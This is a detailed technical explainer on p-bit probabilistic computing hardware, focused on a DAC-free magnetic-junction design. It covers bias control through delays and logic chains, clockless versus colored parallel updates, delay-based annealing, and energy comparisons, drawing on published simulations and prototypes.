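Engineers had solved the general problem before, mostly for stochastic computing, which represents a number by the share of 1s in a random stream of bits. For example, 0.4 might be a stream with four 1s in every ten bits. These circuits need streams with many different shares of 1s, but physical noise sources usually supply fair bits.

The design by Daniels and colleagues uses a chain. Each stage uses a NAND gate, whose output is the opposite of AND, to combine the stream so far with a fair bit from a new junction, then either inverts the result or leaves it unchanged. Every stage doubles the number of available odds, so *n* junctions give all multiples of 1/2ⁿ. To get 3/16, the chain uses four junctions and goes from 1/2 to 3/4, then 3/8, then 3/16. The group simulated this circuit as part of a neural network for recognizing handwritten digits. Digital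 control of an unbiased sMTJ was therefore not entirely new in 2025. The DAC-free team added control through delays, without a shared clock, in a p-bit that takes its input from its neighbors.

*From Entropy Source to Stochastic Bit-Stream* (Moghadam, Masum and colleagues, 2026) compares three circuits that accept fair bits from any source. One is a chain of majority gates, each of which outputs the value shared by at least two of its three inputs. Each gate receives the previous gate's output, a new fair bit and one binary digit of the target probability. If the previous output has probability *p* of being 1 and the digit is *x*, the gate outputs 1 with probability (*p* + *x*)/2. For example, 3/16 is 0.0011 in binary. Starting from zero and taking the digits after the point from right to left, the probabilities are 1/2, 3/4, 3/8 and 3/16, the same steps as in the NAND chain.

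Another of their circuits reads several fair bits as a whole number and compares it with the target. With four bits, the number lies between 0 and 15, and if the target is 3, the circuit outputs 1 when the number is below 3. This method is easy to understand and quite accurate. With 8-bit numbers, the share of 1s in streams of 1,024 bits was off by 1.00 percentage point on average, against 0.97 for a random generator in software. Most of that error is sampling noise. With 3-bit numbers, the error stayed above 6 points however long the stream was, because the odds could only change in steps of an eighth.

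The remaining circuit uses a counter, and is a good stochastic-computing circuit but a bad p-bit. For a target of 11/16, it takes 16 fair bits, of which eight are 1 on average, and changes the first three 0s to 1s, so the output averages eleven 1s, as intended. But the output is always 1 until the third 0 arrives, typically around the sixth bit, and is 50/50 after that. A p-bit needs the right odds at each update, so a network that used this stream one bit at a time would sample from the wrong distribution.

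All of these circuits except the counter rely on bits that are independent of one another. In the design by Daniels and colleagues, the clock waits long enough between readings that a junction's earlier state no longer affects the next one, so the junction's exact speed hardly matters. They estimated that any barrier up to about 5 *kT* would work. In the delay calculation above, the adjustable odds come instead from the partial correlation that remains after a short delay. This method can use one junction where the chain uses several, but the junction's relaxation time has to be known.

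Signal delays can also set the odds, without any magnet. *APUF-SNG* (Williams, Moghadam and colleagues, 2026) simulates a circuit that sends copies of a signal down two nearly equal paths, where a latch records which copy arrives first. The result is always the same if one path is much faster, but electrical noise decides it if the two are almost equal. A head start of 0.71 standard deviations of the noise gives a 1 about 76% of the time. Each of eight stages can swap the two paths or leave them, which gives 256 different head starts. Between 5% and 95%, neighboring odds are then at most 3 percentage points apart, and with 16 stages that gap shrinks to 0.03 percentage points. The head starts come from accidental manufacturing differences, so every chip needs its own measurement and list of settings, much as sMTJs need calibration.

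A p-bit can separate its random source from its control and still need a converter. *Configurable p-Neurons Using Modular p-Bits* (Bunaiyan, Alsharif et al., 2026), co-authored by Camsari, describes simulations of a p-bit in which two sMTJs in series produce a fluctuating voltage and an amplifier compares it with the input voltage. The input no longer affects the junctions, and the designer no longer has to match each junction to a transistor. But the input is still a voltage, so a machine that computes its sums digitally would still need a DAC to supply it.

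The group also built a fully digital version on an FPGA, using pseudorandom numbers instead of magnets. It adds two of these numbers and compares the total with the input. As with two dice, totals near the middle are more common than extreme ones, which gives the response curve roughly the right S-shape without a stored table. A p-bit's curve can come from a magnet's physics, the distribution of the noise or a set of delays.

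### What the delays cost

A delay takes up space on the chip. It can be built from a chain of inverters, each of which delays a signal by something like 10 picoseconds in a modern process. A delay of 5 nanoseconds, about the relaxation time of the fastest sMTJs, would take around 500 inverters, and a junction with a relaxation time of 2.4 milliseconds would need hundreds of millions.

Slow junctions therefore need a different kind of delay, such as a shift register. This is a row of one-bit memories that pass their contents along at regular intervals. If the register shifts every 0.1 *τ* and covers the last 3 *τ*, it holds 30 bits. Daniels and colleagues counted 20 transistors in a common type of one-bit memory, which makes 600 for this register, compared with three in the original voltage-controlled cell without its DAC. The team may well have found something much more compact, and a DAC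 isn't small either. But control without a DAC still requires hardware, and the comparison depends on the speed of the junctions as well as on the circuit.

Setting the odds more finely takes more hardware. With delays in steps of 0.1 *τ*, the first step moves the AND gate's odds from 50% to 47.6%, a jump of 2.4 points. The 8-bit DAC in the earlier example moves in steps of about 1.6 points near 50%. Halving the delay step roughly halves the jump but doubles the length of the register. The chains need less extra hardware, since one more stage halves the step everywhere and adds only one gate and one fair bit for each output.

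A subtler problem is that reusing bits makes successive outputs correlated. The AND gate's output at one moment and its output a delay *d* later both depend on the same intermediate state of the junction. With *d* equal to *τ*, the gate gives a 1 in 34.2% of cases overall, but in 68.4% of cases if it gave a 1 one delay earlier. Gibbs sampling requires a fresh draw at every update. If the p-bit waits 5 *τ* between updates, the 68.4% falls to 34.8%, which is close enough to 34.2% for most purposes. This agrees with a simulation by Daniels and colleagues, in which successive readings of a junction became uncorrelated when the interval was more than twice the average time between flips, or 4 *τ*. A wait of 5 *τ* allows 40 million updates per second for a junction with a relaxation time of 5 nanoseconds, and about 80 per second for one with a relaxation time of 2.4 milliseconds.

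Sharing a random source among several p-bits saves hardware but can create links that aren't in the problem. If two unlinked p-bits with 50/50 odds compare the same random number with the same target, they always agree, although they should agree only half the time. Bunaiyan and colleagues nevertheless had three digital units share one generator in a small network that acts as an AND gate, and the network visited its states with the expected Boltzmann frequencies. This is expected if the units update one after another and each draws a new number. Moghadam and colleagues give a corresponding rule for their converters, that independent outputs require separate random bits. In a delay-based circuit, p-bits that share a junction would have to use stretches of its signal several relaxation times apart, so each added p-bit would lower the maximum update rate for all of them.

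## How can many p-bits update at once without spoiling the result?

Gibbs sampling updates one p-bit at a time. On a chip with a million p-bits, all but one would sit idle at any moment, so designers want many to update together. But if two linked p-bits update at the same instant, each uses the other's old state, which can spoil the result.

### Linked p-bits that swap forever

Two p-bits with a strong link that favors agreement might start with one at +1 and the other at −1. If they update in turn, the first copies the second and they agree. If they update together, each copies the other's old state, so they swap values and still disagree. With a strong enough link, they keep swapping practically forever. With a weight of 2 at *T* = 1, each p-bit copies the other with probability 98.2%, and the swapping lasts 28 joint updates on average.

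The pair then agrees for a while, but it falls back into swapping just as easily. With lockstep updates, it agrees exactly half the time in the long run, whatever the weight. It should agree 98.2% of the time for a weight of 2 and 73.1% for the weight of 0.5 in the earlier example. The link has no effect on this long-run figure because A's new state depends only on B's old one and B's only on A's, so the states they hold at any moment come from two separate histories that never affect each other.

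Large networks fail in a similar way. In Max-Cut, every link favors opposite states, so if all the nodes are at +1, they all jump to −1 together and then all jump back. Neither configuration cuts any links. Onizawa and Hanyu (2024), in *Enhanced Convergence in p-bit Based Simulated Annealing with Partial Deactivation*, simulated this on a graph with 800 nodes and 19,176 links, or about 48 links per node. The average state swung between −1 and +1 at every cycle, and the energy rose when it should have fallen.

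A rough calculation shows how the swing begins. If the average state is *a*, a typical node has an input of −48*a*, and at an effective temperature *T* the next average is about −(48/*T*) × *a*. Once *T* drops below 48, each update reverses any small imbalance and makes it larger. The simulation began at a *T* of about 67 and ended at 0.67, so it fell below 48 early.

Onizawa and Hanyu tried two remedies. In one, each p-bit responds to the average of its last four inputs (averaging two or three did not stop the oscillation). In the other, each p-bit has a 50% chance of keeping its previous input for another cycle. Across 16 graphs, the remedies raised the average cut from 0.8% of the best known value to 98.4%. Linked p-bits still update together, though, so neither method is exact Gibbs sampling.

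### Graph coloring

The usual method is graph coloring, which sorts the p-bits into groups with no links inside a group. On a checkerboard where each square links only to the squares directly above, below, left and right of it, every neighbor of a black square is white. All the black squares can therefore update at once while the white ones stay fixed. This gives the same result as updating the black squares one by one in any order, so the sampling stays exact. Then the white squares update. A full sweep takes two steps, regardless of the board's size.

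The same method works in three dimensions, where one group contains the positions whose coordinates add up to an even number and the other contains those that add up to an odd number. The DAC-free team's 512-unit test puzzle was a spin glass on an 8×8×8 grid. If its links join only nearest neighbors, as is standard for such puzzles, two groups of 256 are enough, and a central controller could easily have managed them.

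Other networks need more colors. The triangle from the Max-Cut example needs three, and if every p-bit is linked to every other, each needs its own color and no two can update at once. For such dense networks, Delacour and colleagues describe a workaround that replaces a heavily linked p-bit with several copies, each with fewer links, and then colors the sparser network. But the copies must all have the same value, and the links that enforce this badly disrupt the search for the lowest energy. Delacour and colleagues also mention a newer approach, which keeps the dense links and adds an inertia term to the p-bit rule so that all the p-bits can update at once.

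Coloring also requires extra hardware. Each group needs a clock signal offset from those of the other groups, and the gap must be long enough for the slowest weighted sum to finish. The clock signals have to reach every part of the chip, and a new problem may need a new coloring. An sMTJ doesn't suit this scheme well because its flips are triggered by heat rather than by a clock.

### What the team means by self-coloring

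Self-coloring is meant to get the benefit of coloring without the controller. OPUS Lab says the p-bits in the new design "update naturally without global clocks", and Tohoku University says they "naturally avoid interfering with each other". Live Science attributes this to each p-bit's circuit having its own timing, which staggers the updates.

These descriptions don't make clear whether linked p-bits can still update together. They never do in a properly colored network, but staggered timing alone only makes such collisions rare. The word "coloring" suggests that collisions are impossible, while the explanation in Live Science fits a design in which they are only rare. Tohoku's announcement gives neither a collision rate nor a comparison between the network's statistics and the Boltzmann distribution.

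In a p-bit built on an sMTJ, a DAC sets the odds, but the magnet determines when the output flips. The eight-p-bit computer of 2019 used DACs and had no common clock. Live Science also suggests that DACs cause the problem by pushing all the p-bits at the same time, which seems wrong, at least for sMTJs. Digital circuits normally run on a clock, so the new design may add a way to let p-bits flip without a common clock under digital control.

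Even with no clock, a new state takes time to count. The signal has to reach the neighbors, their sums have to change, and their circuits have to adopt new settings. Any neighbor that updates in the meantime uses an out-of-date input. What matters is the ratio of this delay to the average time between updates. For the two p-bits with a weight of 0.5, the effect can be worked out exactly if each updates at random moments:

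| Delay ÷ average update interval | Share of time in agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% |
| 0.1 | 71.3% |
| 0.2 | 69.7% |
| 0.5 | 65.3% |
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 54.1% |

Random timing is better than lockstep, which gives 50%, but it isn't exact unless the delay is very short. A p-bit with more neighbors is more likely to have a stale input. With six neighbors, as in a cubic grid, the chance that at least one neighbor's update is still on its way is 6% at a ratio of 0.01 and 45% at a ratio of 0.1. Many of these cases are harmless because the neighbor has drawn the same state again.

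Self-coloring is easier with slow junctions. If a junction updates every five relaxation times, a relaxation time of 2.4 milliseconds leaves 12 milliseconds between updates, and a delay of a few nanoseconds is irrelevant. A relaxation time of 5 nanoseconds leaves only 25 nanoseconds, so with a 5-nanosecond delay, the ratio of delay to update interval is 0.2. Makers of commercial chips would want fast junctions, and a test on slow ones wouldn't reveal this problem with delays.

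### A precursor with 800 free-running p-bits

Camsari's group had already tested how much harm such collisions do, using a network of about 800 p-bits built on an FPGA. *Physics-inspired Ising Computing with Ring Oscillator Activated p-bits* (Aadit, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2022) describes the work.

The machine used ten ring oscillators instead of magnets to imitate the different speeds of sMTJs. A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of NOT gates, so it can never settle, and a longer loop oscillates more slowly. The ten loops ran without coordination at frequencies between 5 and 17 megahertz. Each one triggered a share of the p-bits, which drew their random numbers from digital generators. The imitation was imperfect because a ring oscillator ticks regularly, while an sMTJ flips at random moments.

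The group needed hard problems with known answers, so it used "planted" problems. The programmer picks a random configuration to be the answer, then picks loops of four to eight links in the network. In each loop, every link but one gets a weight that favors the planted answer, and the remaining link gets a weight against it. Every configuration violates at least one link in such a loop. The planted answer violates exactly one in each, so it has the lowest energy when all the loops are added together, though other configurations may tie with it.

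For comparison, the group put a colored design on the same FPGA. The network, called a Chimera lattice, needs only two colors, so this version ran on two clocks in opposite phase, at about the average frequency of the ring oscillators. Each run lasted 1.4 milliseconds, or about 13,000 sweeps. The measure was the time needed to find the lowest energy at least once with 99% probability:

time to solution = run time × ln(1 − 0.99) / ln(1 − *p*)

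where *p* is the chance that a single run succeeds. If half of the runs succeed, this comes to 9.3 milliseconds, and if a tenth do, to 61 milliseconds.

Aadit and colleagues ran 100 problems at each of nine sizes. Time to solution grew with problem size at a similar rate on the colored and free-running machines, although the free-running one sometimes updated linked p-bits at the same time or before their sums were ready. The colored machine was still better on every problem. Both were about 100,000 times faster than ordinary one-at-a-time Gibbs sampling on a CPU, but the CPU program was written in Python and is a weak baseline.

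This is decent evidence that a search can succeed despite some collisions. It is weaker evidence for self-coloring, because the group used the coloring to assign the clocks. It never gave the same oscillator to two p-bits of opposite colors, so linked p-bits could collide only when two different clocks happened to tick at nearly the same time. The experiment also measured how well the network found the lowest energy, which a network can do well even if it visits its other configurations with the wrong frequencies.

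In UC Santa Barbara's *Probabilistic Computers Keep Winning* (2025), published a month before the IEDM talk, Camsari describes work with Northwestern University in which p-bits carefully synchronized by a clock performed as well as p-bits updating independently. Simpler hardware is therefore a stronger argument for self-coloring than better answers.

### Stale inputs at nanosecond speeds

A different group at Tohoku has questioned whether the hardware is cheaper. The April 2026 simulations by Onizawa and Hanyu, which also showed that coarse DACs are often good enough, compared clocked and clockless p-bits on ten Max-Cut graphs with 800 to 2,000 nodes. Each new state took 5 nanoseconds to reach the other p-bits, and each run lasted 500 nanoseconds.

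In the clockless version, each node updated at random moments. These were its best results at five average speeds:

| Average update interval | Delay ÷ interval | Updates per node | Links cut, relative to the best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ns | 1 | 100 | 86.7% |
| 7.5 ns | 0.67 | 67 | 93.7% |
| 10 ns | 0.5 | 50 | 94.9% |
| 15 ns | 0.33 | 33 | 94.5% |
| 20 ns | 0.25 | 25 | 94.2% |

Fast updates give poor results because the nodes use stale inputs, and coarse DACs make this worse. Slow updates give each node fewer chances to find a good state. This tradeoff is partly due to the very short run. The 2022 experiment allowed about 13,000 sweeps, while a node here gets at most 100 updates. In a longer run, clockless p-bits could probably update slowly enough to avoid stale inputs with little loss of quality.

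The clocked version ticked every 5 nanoseconds, so each new state arrived just in time for the next tick. The network oscillated as in the earlier study when every node updated at every tick, but the oscillation died away when half of the nodes or fewer did. With a random third of the nodes updating at each tick, the network reached 95.3% of the best known cut, slightly better than the best clockless result. Updating a third that were adjacent in memory gave only 90.3%. Choosing nodes spaced at regular intervals also gave 95.3% and needed simpler control circuits than a random choice.

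This scheme can slightly change the network's long-run distribution, because two linked p-bits can still update in the same tick, although Onizawa and Hanyu argue that it only slows the network down. If the two p-bits with a weight of 0.5 each update with probability one third per tick, they agree 69.3% of the time instead of 73.1%. The error is smaller than in lockstep, but a user who needs correct probabilities would still want a proper coloring.

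They also ran a version that updated the nodes strictly one by one, with no stale inputs. It had the highest cut on all four graphs they tried. The differences were not statistically significant, but the test they used cannot give a significant result with only four graphs. They use this version only as a reference for quality, because updating 2,000 nodes in turn within a 5-nanosecond tick would need an impossibly fast clock.

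### Does the cost argument apply without DACs?

The best clocked design had a cost score of 0.31, compared with 0.75 for the best clockless one, at almost the same quality. The clocked design scores lower because three nodes can take turns using one physical p-bit and its DAC. A clockless design can't easily share p-bits this way because it has no clock to schedule the turns.

Onizawa and Hanyu cite the DAC-free paper and place its p-bits at the "extreme low-precision limit" of their range. They conclude that such p-bits suit optimization and inference that tolerate coarse inputs, but not work that needs fine numerical control. They didn't simulate a delay-based p-bit, though, and the label is doubtful because a delay circuit can offer as many settings as it has delay steps. The lowest precision they simulated was a 1-bit DAC, which allows only two input values. In the AND-gate example, delay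 steps of a tenth of the relaxation time were not much coarser near 50% than the steps of an 8-bit DAC.

Their published costs imply equal charges for a p-bit and a 12-bit DAC, which gives the formula

cost = (1 + *b*/12) / (2*c*)

where *b* is the number of DAC bits and *c* the number of nodes that share a p-bit. Removing the DAC means dropping the term *b*/12:

| Design | Links cut, relative to the best known | Cost with DACs | Cost without DACs |
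|---|---|---|---|
| Clockless, 6-bit DACs, no sharing | 94.9% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Clocked, 10-bit DACs, three nodes per p-bit | 95.3% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Clockless, at most 4 bits, no sharing | 94.6% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Clocked, at most 4 bits, three nodes per p-bit | 95.2% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

(The last column recalculates the cost only. The cuts come from the simulations with DACs.)

So the argument for sharing doesn't depend on DACs. Without them, the clocked design needs a third as much hardware as the clockless one, and with them, the best clocked design needed 41% as much. The recalculated figures understate the hardware for the DAC-free p-bit because they leave out its delay circuit. Including that circuit would increase both totals in the same proportion and leave the ratio at one third, so a bulky delay circuit would be one more reason to share it.

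However, the formula leaves out the control hardware, some of which self-coloring should save. A clocked design that shares its p-bits needs memory for the waiting states, circuits that choose which nodes update next, and a clock network. Onizawa and Hanyu discuss this hardware but don't quantify it. Sharing is also harder with delay-based p-bits. The junction needs about five relaxation times between draws, so three nodes that take turns each wait about fifteen. Onizawa and Hanyu's result fairly challenges the idea that clockless p-bits automatically need less hardware, but settling the question for this circuit would require measured areas for the delays, the clocks and the control logic.

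### Uneven timing can help

P-bits that run at different speeds are less likely to change together, so manufacturing differences might even be useful. In *GPU-accelerated simulated annealing based on p-bits with real-world device-variability modeling*, Onizawa and Hanyu (2026) tested this on nine Max-Cut graphs with 800 to 20,000 nodes. They gave each simulated p-bit its own errors in timing, response strength and offset, and could adjust the spread of each type of error separately.

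On the 800-node graph that had oscillated in the earlier study, a moderate spread in timing left the energy unstable. With twice that spread, the energy fell steadily to near the lowest value. Differences in offset had little effect on the energy. In most cases, the plain method still did worse than the two remedies that average or hold inputs, which reached good cuts with or without timing differences.

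The benefit came from breaking up an oscillation that a shared clock had caused, so it may not carry over to p-bits that already update at random moments. Heat flips each free-running sMTJ independently, so even identical ones fall out of step. The new design could still gain a little from differences in timing. It presumably compensates for slow junctions by giving them longer delays, and if those p-bits also update less often, correcting the odds would not remove the differences in timing.

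## How does the chip narrow its search to one good answer?

A p-bit network at a fixed effective temperature never settles permanently on one answer. A hot network reaches good configurations but leaves them again, while a cold one can stay in a mediocre configuration for a very long time. Simulated annealing starts with a hot network and cools it gradually. It is named after the slow cooling that removes defects from metals and crystals.

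### A trap with three p-bits

Three p-bits are enough to show the problem. Each pair has a link of weight 1, and each p-bit has a bias of 0.5 toward +1. The energy depends only on how many of them are at +1:

| P-bits at +1 | Configurations | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −4.5 |

The best configuration has all three at +1. The one with all three at −1 is a trap, or local minimum, because any single flip raises the energy by 3. The network has to go through configurations worse than the trap to reach the best one.

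In the trap, each p-bit has an input of −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. By the p-bit rule, an update moves it to +1 anyway with probability 1/(1 + exp(3/*T*)). If each update picks one of the three p-bits at random, the effective temperature has these effects:

| *T* | Chance that an update leaves the trap | Average updates from the trap to the best configuration | Long-run share of time in the best configuration |
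|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.6% | 18 | 19.2% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 17 | 42.7% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 48 | 92.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 693 | 99.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.0006% | 249,000 | 99.999% |

At *T* = 10 the network finds the best configuration quickly but soon leaves it. At *T* = 0.25 it would stay there almost permanently, but it takes about 250,000 updates to get there from the trap.

If the network starts from a random configuration and the temperature drops to almost zero at once, every p-bit follows the sign of its input, and one run in four ends in the trap. A few hundred updates at *T* = 1 before the drop reduce this to about one run in twenty. A few thousand updates at *T* = 0.5 reduce it to one in 400.

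Cooling more slowly therefore improves the odds of reaching the lowest energy, and mathematicians have proved that sufficiently slow annealing does reach it. But the schedule in the classic proof is far too slow for practical use, so engineers cool faster and accept that some runs will fail.

### Cooling means multiplying every input

Each p-bit responds to *I*/*T*, so cooling from *T* = 10 to *T* = 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying every input by 20. According to Delacour and colleagues, digital machines usually do this either by multiplying each input by 1/*T* on the chip or by reloading all the weights at a new scale.

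Reloading a large network means rewriting many weights. An 8×8×8 grid with links between nearest neighbors has 1,344 links, or 1,536 if opposite faces also connect. A schedule with 100 temperatures would need more than 130,000 weight changes, and a grid of a million p-bits has about 3 million links to rewrite at every step. Multiplying the inputs avoids the rewriting but requires multipliers, which the weighted sum doesn't need because it uses only additions and subtractions.

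How much this matters depends on the speed of the machine. The 80-sMTJ computer in *Energy-efficient superparamagnetic Ising machine and its application to traveling salesman problems* had a microcontroller that read the junctions and calculated new DAC voltages at every step, so one more multiplication would make little difference. But if p-bits update every 25 nanoseconds, a slow temperature change could delay the whole machine. Delacour and colleagues warn that hardware loses its speed advantage when changing the temperature takes longer than drawing a sample. They recommend a single physical setting that acts on every p-bit at once.

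### Delay as a temperature control

According to Tohoku University, that setting in the DAC-free design is the delay time in the p-bit circuit, which the team varies gradually. OPUS Lab calls this "true on-chip annealing".

The AND/OR circuit from the earlier example of delay control could do this, though the team's own circuit may differ. A longer delay moves the circuit's odds further from 50/50, as a lower temperature would. If a shift register provides the delay, the weighted sum can set the number of steps and the register's shift rate can set the length of each step. Slowing the shift rate then lengthens every delay in proportion, which cools the whole network without changing any weights.

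In this simple circuit, however, longer delays only approximate cooling. Take two p-bits whose delays start at 0.1 and 0.4 of the relaxation time:

| All delays multiplied by | Equivalent input of the first p-bit | Equivalent input of the second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.166 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.283 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.166 | 0.423 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.283 | 0.522 | 1.8 |

Proper cooling would keep the ratio at 3.5. In this design, the strong input levels off while the weak one keeps rising, so the network stops following the Boltzmann distribution of the original problem. This distortion might be acceptable for a search, but not for sampling at a prescribed temperature. A better circuit could reduce it, for example by combining more delayed copies.

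The cold end of the schedule also requires p-bits to follow their inputs very reliably. If each of 512 p-bits had a 1% chance of going against its input, about five would do so at any moment, and all 512 would follow their inputs only about 0.6% of the time. For all of them to follow their inputs at least half the time, the chance must be below about 0.14% per p-bit. The AND circuit would need at least nine delayed copies to produce a probability that low. A machine can avoid this requirement by recording the lowest-energy configuration it visits, but it then needs extra circuits to track the energy.

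Junctions flip faster on a warmer chip, so heating the chip lowers the *effective* temperature at a given delay. A small drift probably does little harm during annealing, when the effective temperature is changing anyway.

### Annealing with a read voltage

The French prototype that solved the 24-node Max-Cut problem mentioned earlier also cools its whole network with one setting, in this case a voltage. The machine, described in *Intrinsic annealing in a hybrid memristor-magnetic tunnel junction Ising machine* (Iftakher, Levices and colleagues, 2026), combines sMTJs with memristors, which are resistors that keep their programmed conductance without power.

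Each memristor stores one weight as a conductance. The machine represents the p-bits' states as voltages of size *V*, the read voltage, and applies them to a grid of memristors. The current through each memristor is its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a row add up to

current = (Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *m*ⱼ + *h*ᵢ) × *V*

The expression in brackets is the p-bit's usual input, so doubling *V* doubles every input and halves the effective temperature. An amplifier turns the current into a voltage for the sMTJ, centered on the value at which the junction is equally likely to be in either state.

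The group tested this link with six configurations. At a read voltage of 20 millivolts, the junction's probabilities all stayed near 50%. As the voltage rose to 50 and then 100 millivolts, the probabilities for the same configurations spread toward 0 and 100%.

For the two test problems, a computer linked the memristors to a single sMTJ, which served as each p-bit in the network in turn. The computer read the current from the memristors, applied the corresponding voltage to the sMTJ, recorded the result as the p-bit's new state and moved on to the next p-bit.

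| | Weighted Max-Cut | Graph coloring |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24 nodes | 10 nodes, three colors |
| P-bits represented | 24 | 30 |
| Updates per run | 7,200 | 1,500 |
| Result | best cut in all three trials | valid coloring in all three trials |

In the coloring problem, linked nodes had to have different colors. It needed 30 p-bits because each node has one for every possible color. (Here coloring is the problem to solve, rather than a way to schedule updates.)

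In the cooling schedule described by Iftakher, Levices and colleagues (2025, preprint), the read voltage rose from 30–40 millivolts to about 250 millivolts, changing every 50 updates. This lowered the effective temperature by a factor of six to eight. An exhaustive search on an ordinary computer confirmed both answers. The group also reran the coloring problem a month later without reprogramming the memristors and got the right answer again. Software replaced the sMTJ in that run, so the rerun tested only how well the memristors had kept their values.

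These are small problems with three trials each, but the machine shows that a designer can anneal without rewriting weights or going fully digital. The group's plan for a full machine also avoids a DAC for every p-bit, using only two shared DACs for the positive and negative read voltages. However, the machine's weights are analog, so they have limited precision and can drift. The DAC-free p-bit can keep its weights in exact digital form, and only its temperature depends on an analog quantity, the length of a delay.

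### The 512-unit spin glass

The DAC-free team tested annealing on a much larger problem, a three-dimensional spin glass with 8×8×8 = 512 units. A spin glass mixes links that favor agreement with links that favor disagreement, so in many small loops at least one link is always violated, as in the planted loops described earlier. In a three-dimensional grid, neighboring loops share links, so fixing one loop often breaks another, which creates a huge number of traps like the one in the three-p-bit example.

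Tohoku University reports that gradual cooling brought the system to its ground state, the configuration with the lowest energy. The team could not have checked this as the French group did, by trying every configuration, because 512 units have about 10¹⁵⁴ of them. It would have needed either a reliable solver for comparison or a problem built around a known answer. The university's announcement doesn't specify which it used.

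The announcement also doesn't make clear whether the annealing ran on hardware. The caption for the p-bits' response curves calls them "measurement results", but the caption for the spin glass says only that the annealing used "the proposed probabilistic-bit (p-bit) circuit". That could mean a physical machine, a simulation based on measured junctions, or a mixture.

The team probably did not wire up 512 separate sMTJs. In a Japanese press release from June 2026, Tohoku University (2026) described demonstrations until then as small, with around 100 bits and individual magnetic devices cabled to control circuits. A 512-junction machine from the same university six months earlier would not fit that description. Also in June, Tohoku University's *Spintronics P-Computer Ready for Scale-up* (2026) presented a single p-bit on a silicon chip as a world first. So "on-chip annealing" probably refers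 to where the temperature control would sit in a finished design, and is little evidence of how the team ran the test.

A few real junctions could still have produced the random bits for all 512 units in turn, as one junction did for 24 in the French machine. Camsari's group also had experience imitating sMTJs on an FPGA. Either method would reasonably test the annealing principle, but not whether hundreds of different junctions, each with its own delay circuit, can all cool on the same schedule.

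If the circuit model is realistic, the result is good evidence that delays can cover a wide enough range of effective temperatures for a hard search, because the network must have been hot enough to escape traps and then cold enough to settle. The result is weak evidence about performance, partly because a 512-unit spin glass is not large by current standards. Camsari's group has already run ones with thousands of units on FPGAs.

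The announcement doesn't say how often a run reaches the ground state, which determines how many runs are needed. Finding the ground state with 99% probability takes seven runs if half of all runs reach it, but 459 if only one in a hundred does. The announcement also doesn't report how many runs the team made or how many different spin glasses it tried.

It gives no running time either. Suppose a run takes 10,000 sweeps and each p-bit waits five relaxation times between updates. The run would last a quarter of a millisecond with the fastest sMTJs, which have a relaxation time of 5 nanoseconds. It would last two minutes with junctions like the fastest of the five that Singh and colleagues measured, which had a relaxation time of 2.4 milliseconds.

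Other groups working with magnetic junctions have published this kind of comparison. Spintronics-Info's *Researchers demonstrate spintronic probabilistic processors that outpace CPUs on optimization problems* describes a 144-device machine from the National University of Singapore that makes 14.4 million updates per second. The machine was 123 times faster than conventional Gibbs sampling but only 3.2 times faster than a CPU, so the speedup depends heavily on the baseline. A claim that the DAC-free design is fast would also need a comparison with a strong baseline.

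For spin glasses, that rival should probably include parallel tempering, which runs several copies of the network at different fixed temperatures and sometimes swaps their configurations. If a hot copy has a lower energy than a colder one, the two always swap. Otherwise they swap with probability exp(−Δ*β* Δ*E*), where Δ*β* is the difference in 1/*T* and Δ*E* is the difference in energy. For copies at *T* = 1 and *T* = 0.5 with energies of −8 and −10, the probability is 13.5%. Low-energy configurations thus move to the cold copies, while the hot copies keep exploring.

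Delacour and colleagues report that an adaptive version of this method beat repeated annealing runs on spin glasses, though the margin can be modest. A delay-based machine could easily give each copy its own temperature. Swapping would be harder, because the controller needs each copy's total energy at a definite moment, and free-running p-bits keep flipping while it adds up the links.

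## How much energy does the design save?

Tohoku University claimed that the DAC-free p-bit needs "far less area and power" but gave no figures. OPUS Lab's notice of the paper doesn't give any either, and ScienceBlog's *Engineers Remove Analog Bottleneck From Next-Gen Probabilistic Computing* reported that the team had released no specific figures for either saving. The four-page conference paper may contain a power measurement, but the announcements and press reports don't include one. Onizawa and Hanyu cite the paper for the idea that designers can reduce or remove DAC overhead, but they don't quantify the saving.

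It also isn't clear which "alternatives" the university had in mind. Live Science compares the new control circuit with a DAC. But a designer can also avoid DACs by building the whole p-bit from ordinary transistors, with pseudorandom numbers in place of a magnet. The new p-bit could use much less power than a DAC-based one but more than an all-digital one.

### Energy per bit, per update and per problem

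Published energy figures for p-bits measure different things. Energy per random bit covers only the circuit that produces the random 0 or 1. Energy per update also includes fetching the weights and adding up the p-bit's input. Solving a problem takes many updates, often over several runs:

energy per solved problem = energy per update × updates per run × number of runs

A circuit that makes random bits with a hundredth of the energy doesn't necessarily reduce the energy per solution by the same factor. The weighted sum may use as much energy as before, and the number of updates needed may change.

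A femtojoule (fJ) is a millionth of a billionth of a joule, and a picojoule (pJ) is 1,000 femtojoules. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a circuit that draws 10 microwatts for a nanosecond uses 10 fJ.

### The 2024 study

The best-known energy comparison comes from the same two universities and predates the DAC-free design. It is part of the five-sMTJ work described earlier, published in final form as Singh, Kobayashi and colleagues' *CMOS plus stochastic nanomagnets enabling heterogeneous computers for probabilistic inference and learning* (2024).

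In that prototype, the sMTJs acted as irregular clocks. They fluctuated with 50/50 odds, and their flips triggered digital p-bits on an FPGA. Each digital p-bit had a pseudorandom number generator, a lookup table that stored the tanh curve, and a comparator that set the output to 0 or 1.

The group tested whether the magnets could improve a small random number generator, the linear feedback shift register (LFSR). At each step, an LFSR shifts its bits by one place and fills the gap with a logical combination of some of them. Its numbers follow a fixed pattern, but using a magnet to time each step makes the pattern unpredictable. For comparison, the group also used Xoshiro, a larger generator with much better statistics.

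The inference test used a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits. Five p-bits represented its inputs and outputs, and the weights made the eight correct additions more likely than the 24 incorrect ones. With plain LFSRs, the network's statistics stopped getting closer to the Boltzmann distribution after about 10,000 sweeps, but they kept getting closer up to a million sweeps with Xoshiro or magnet-clocked LFSRs.

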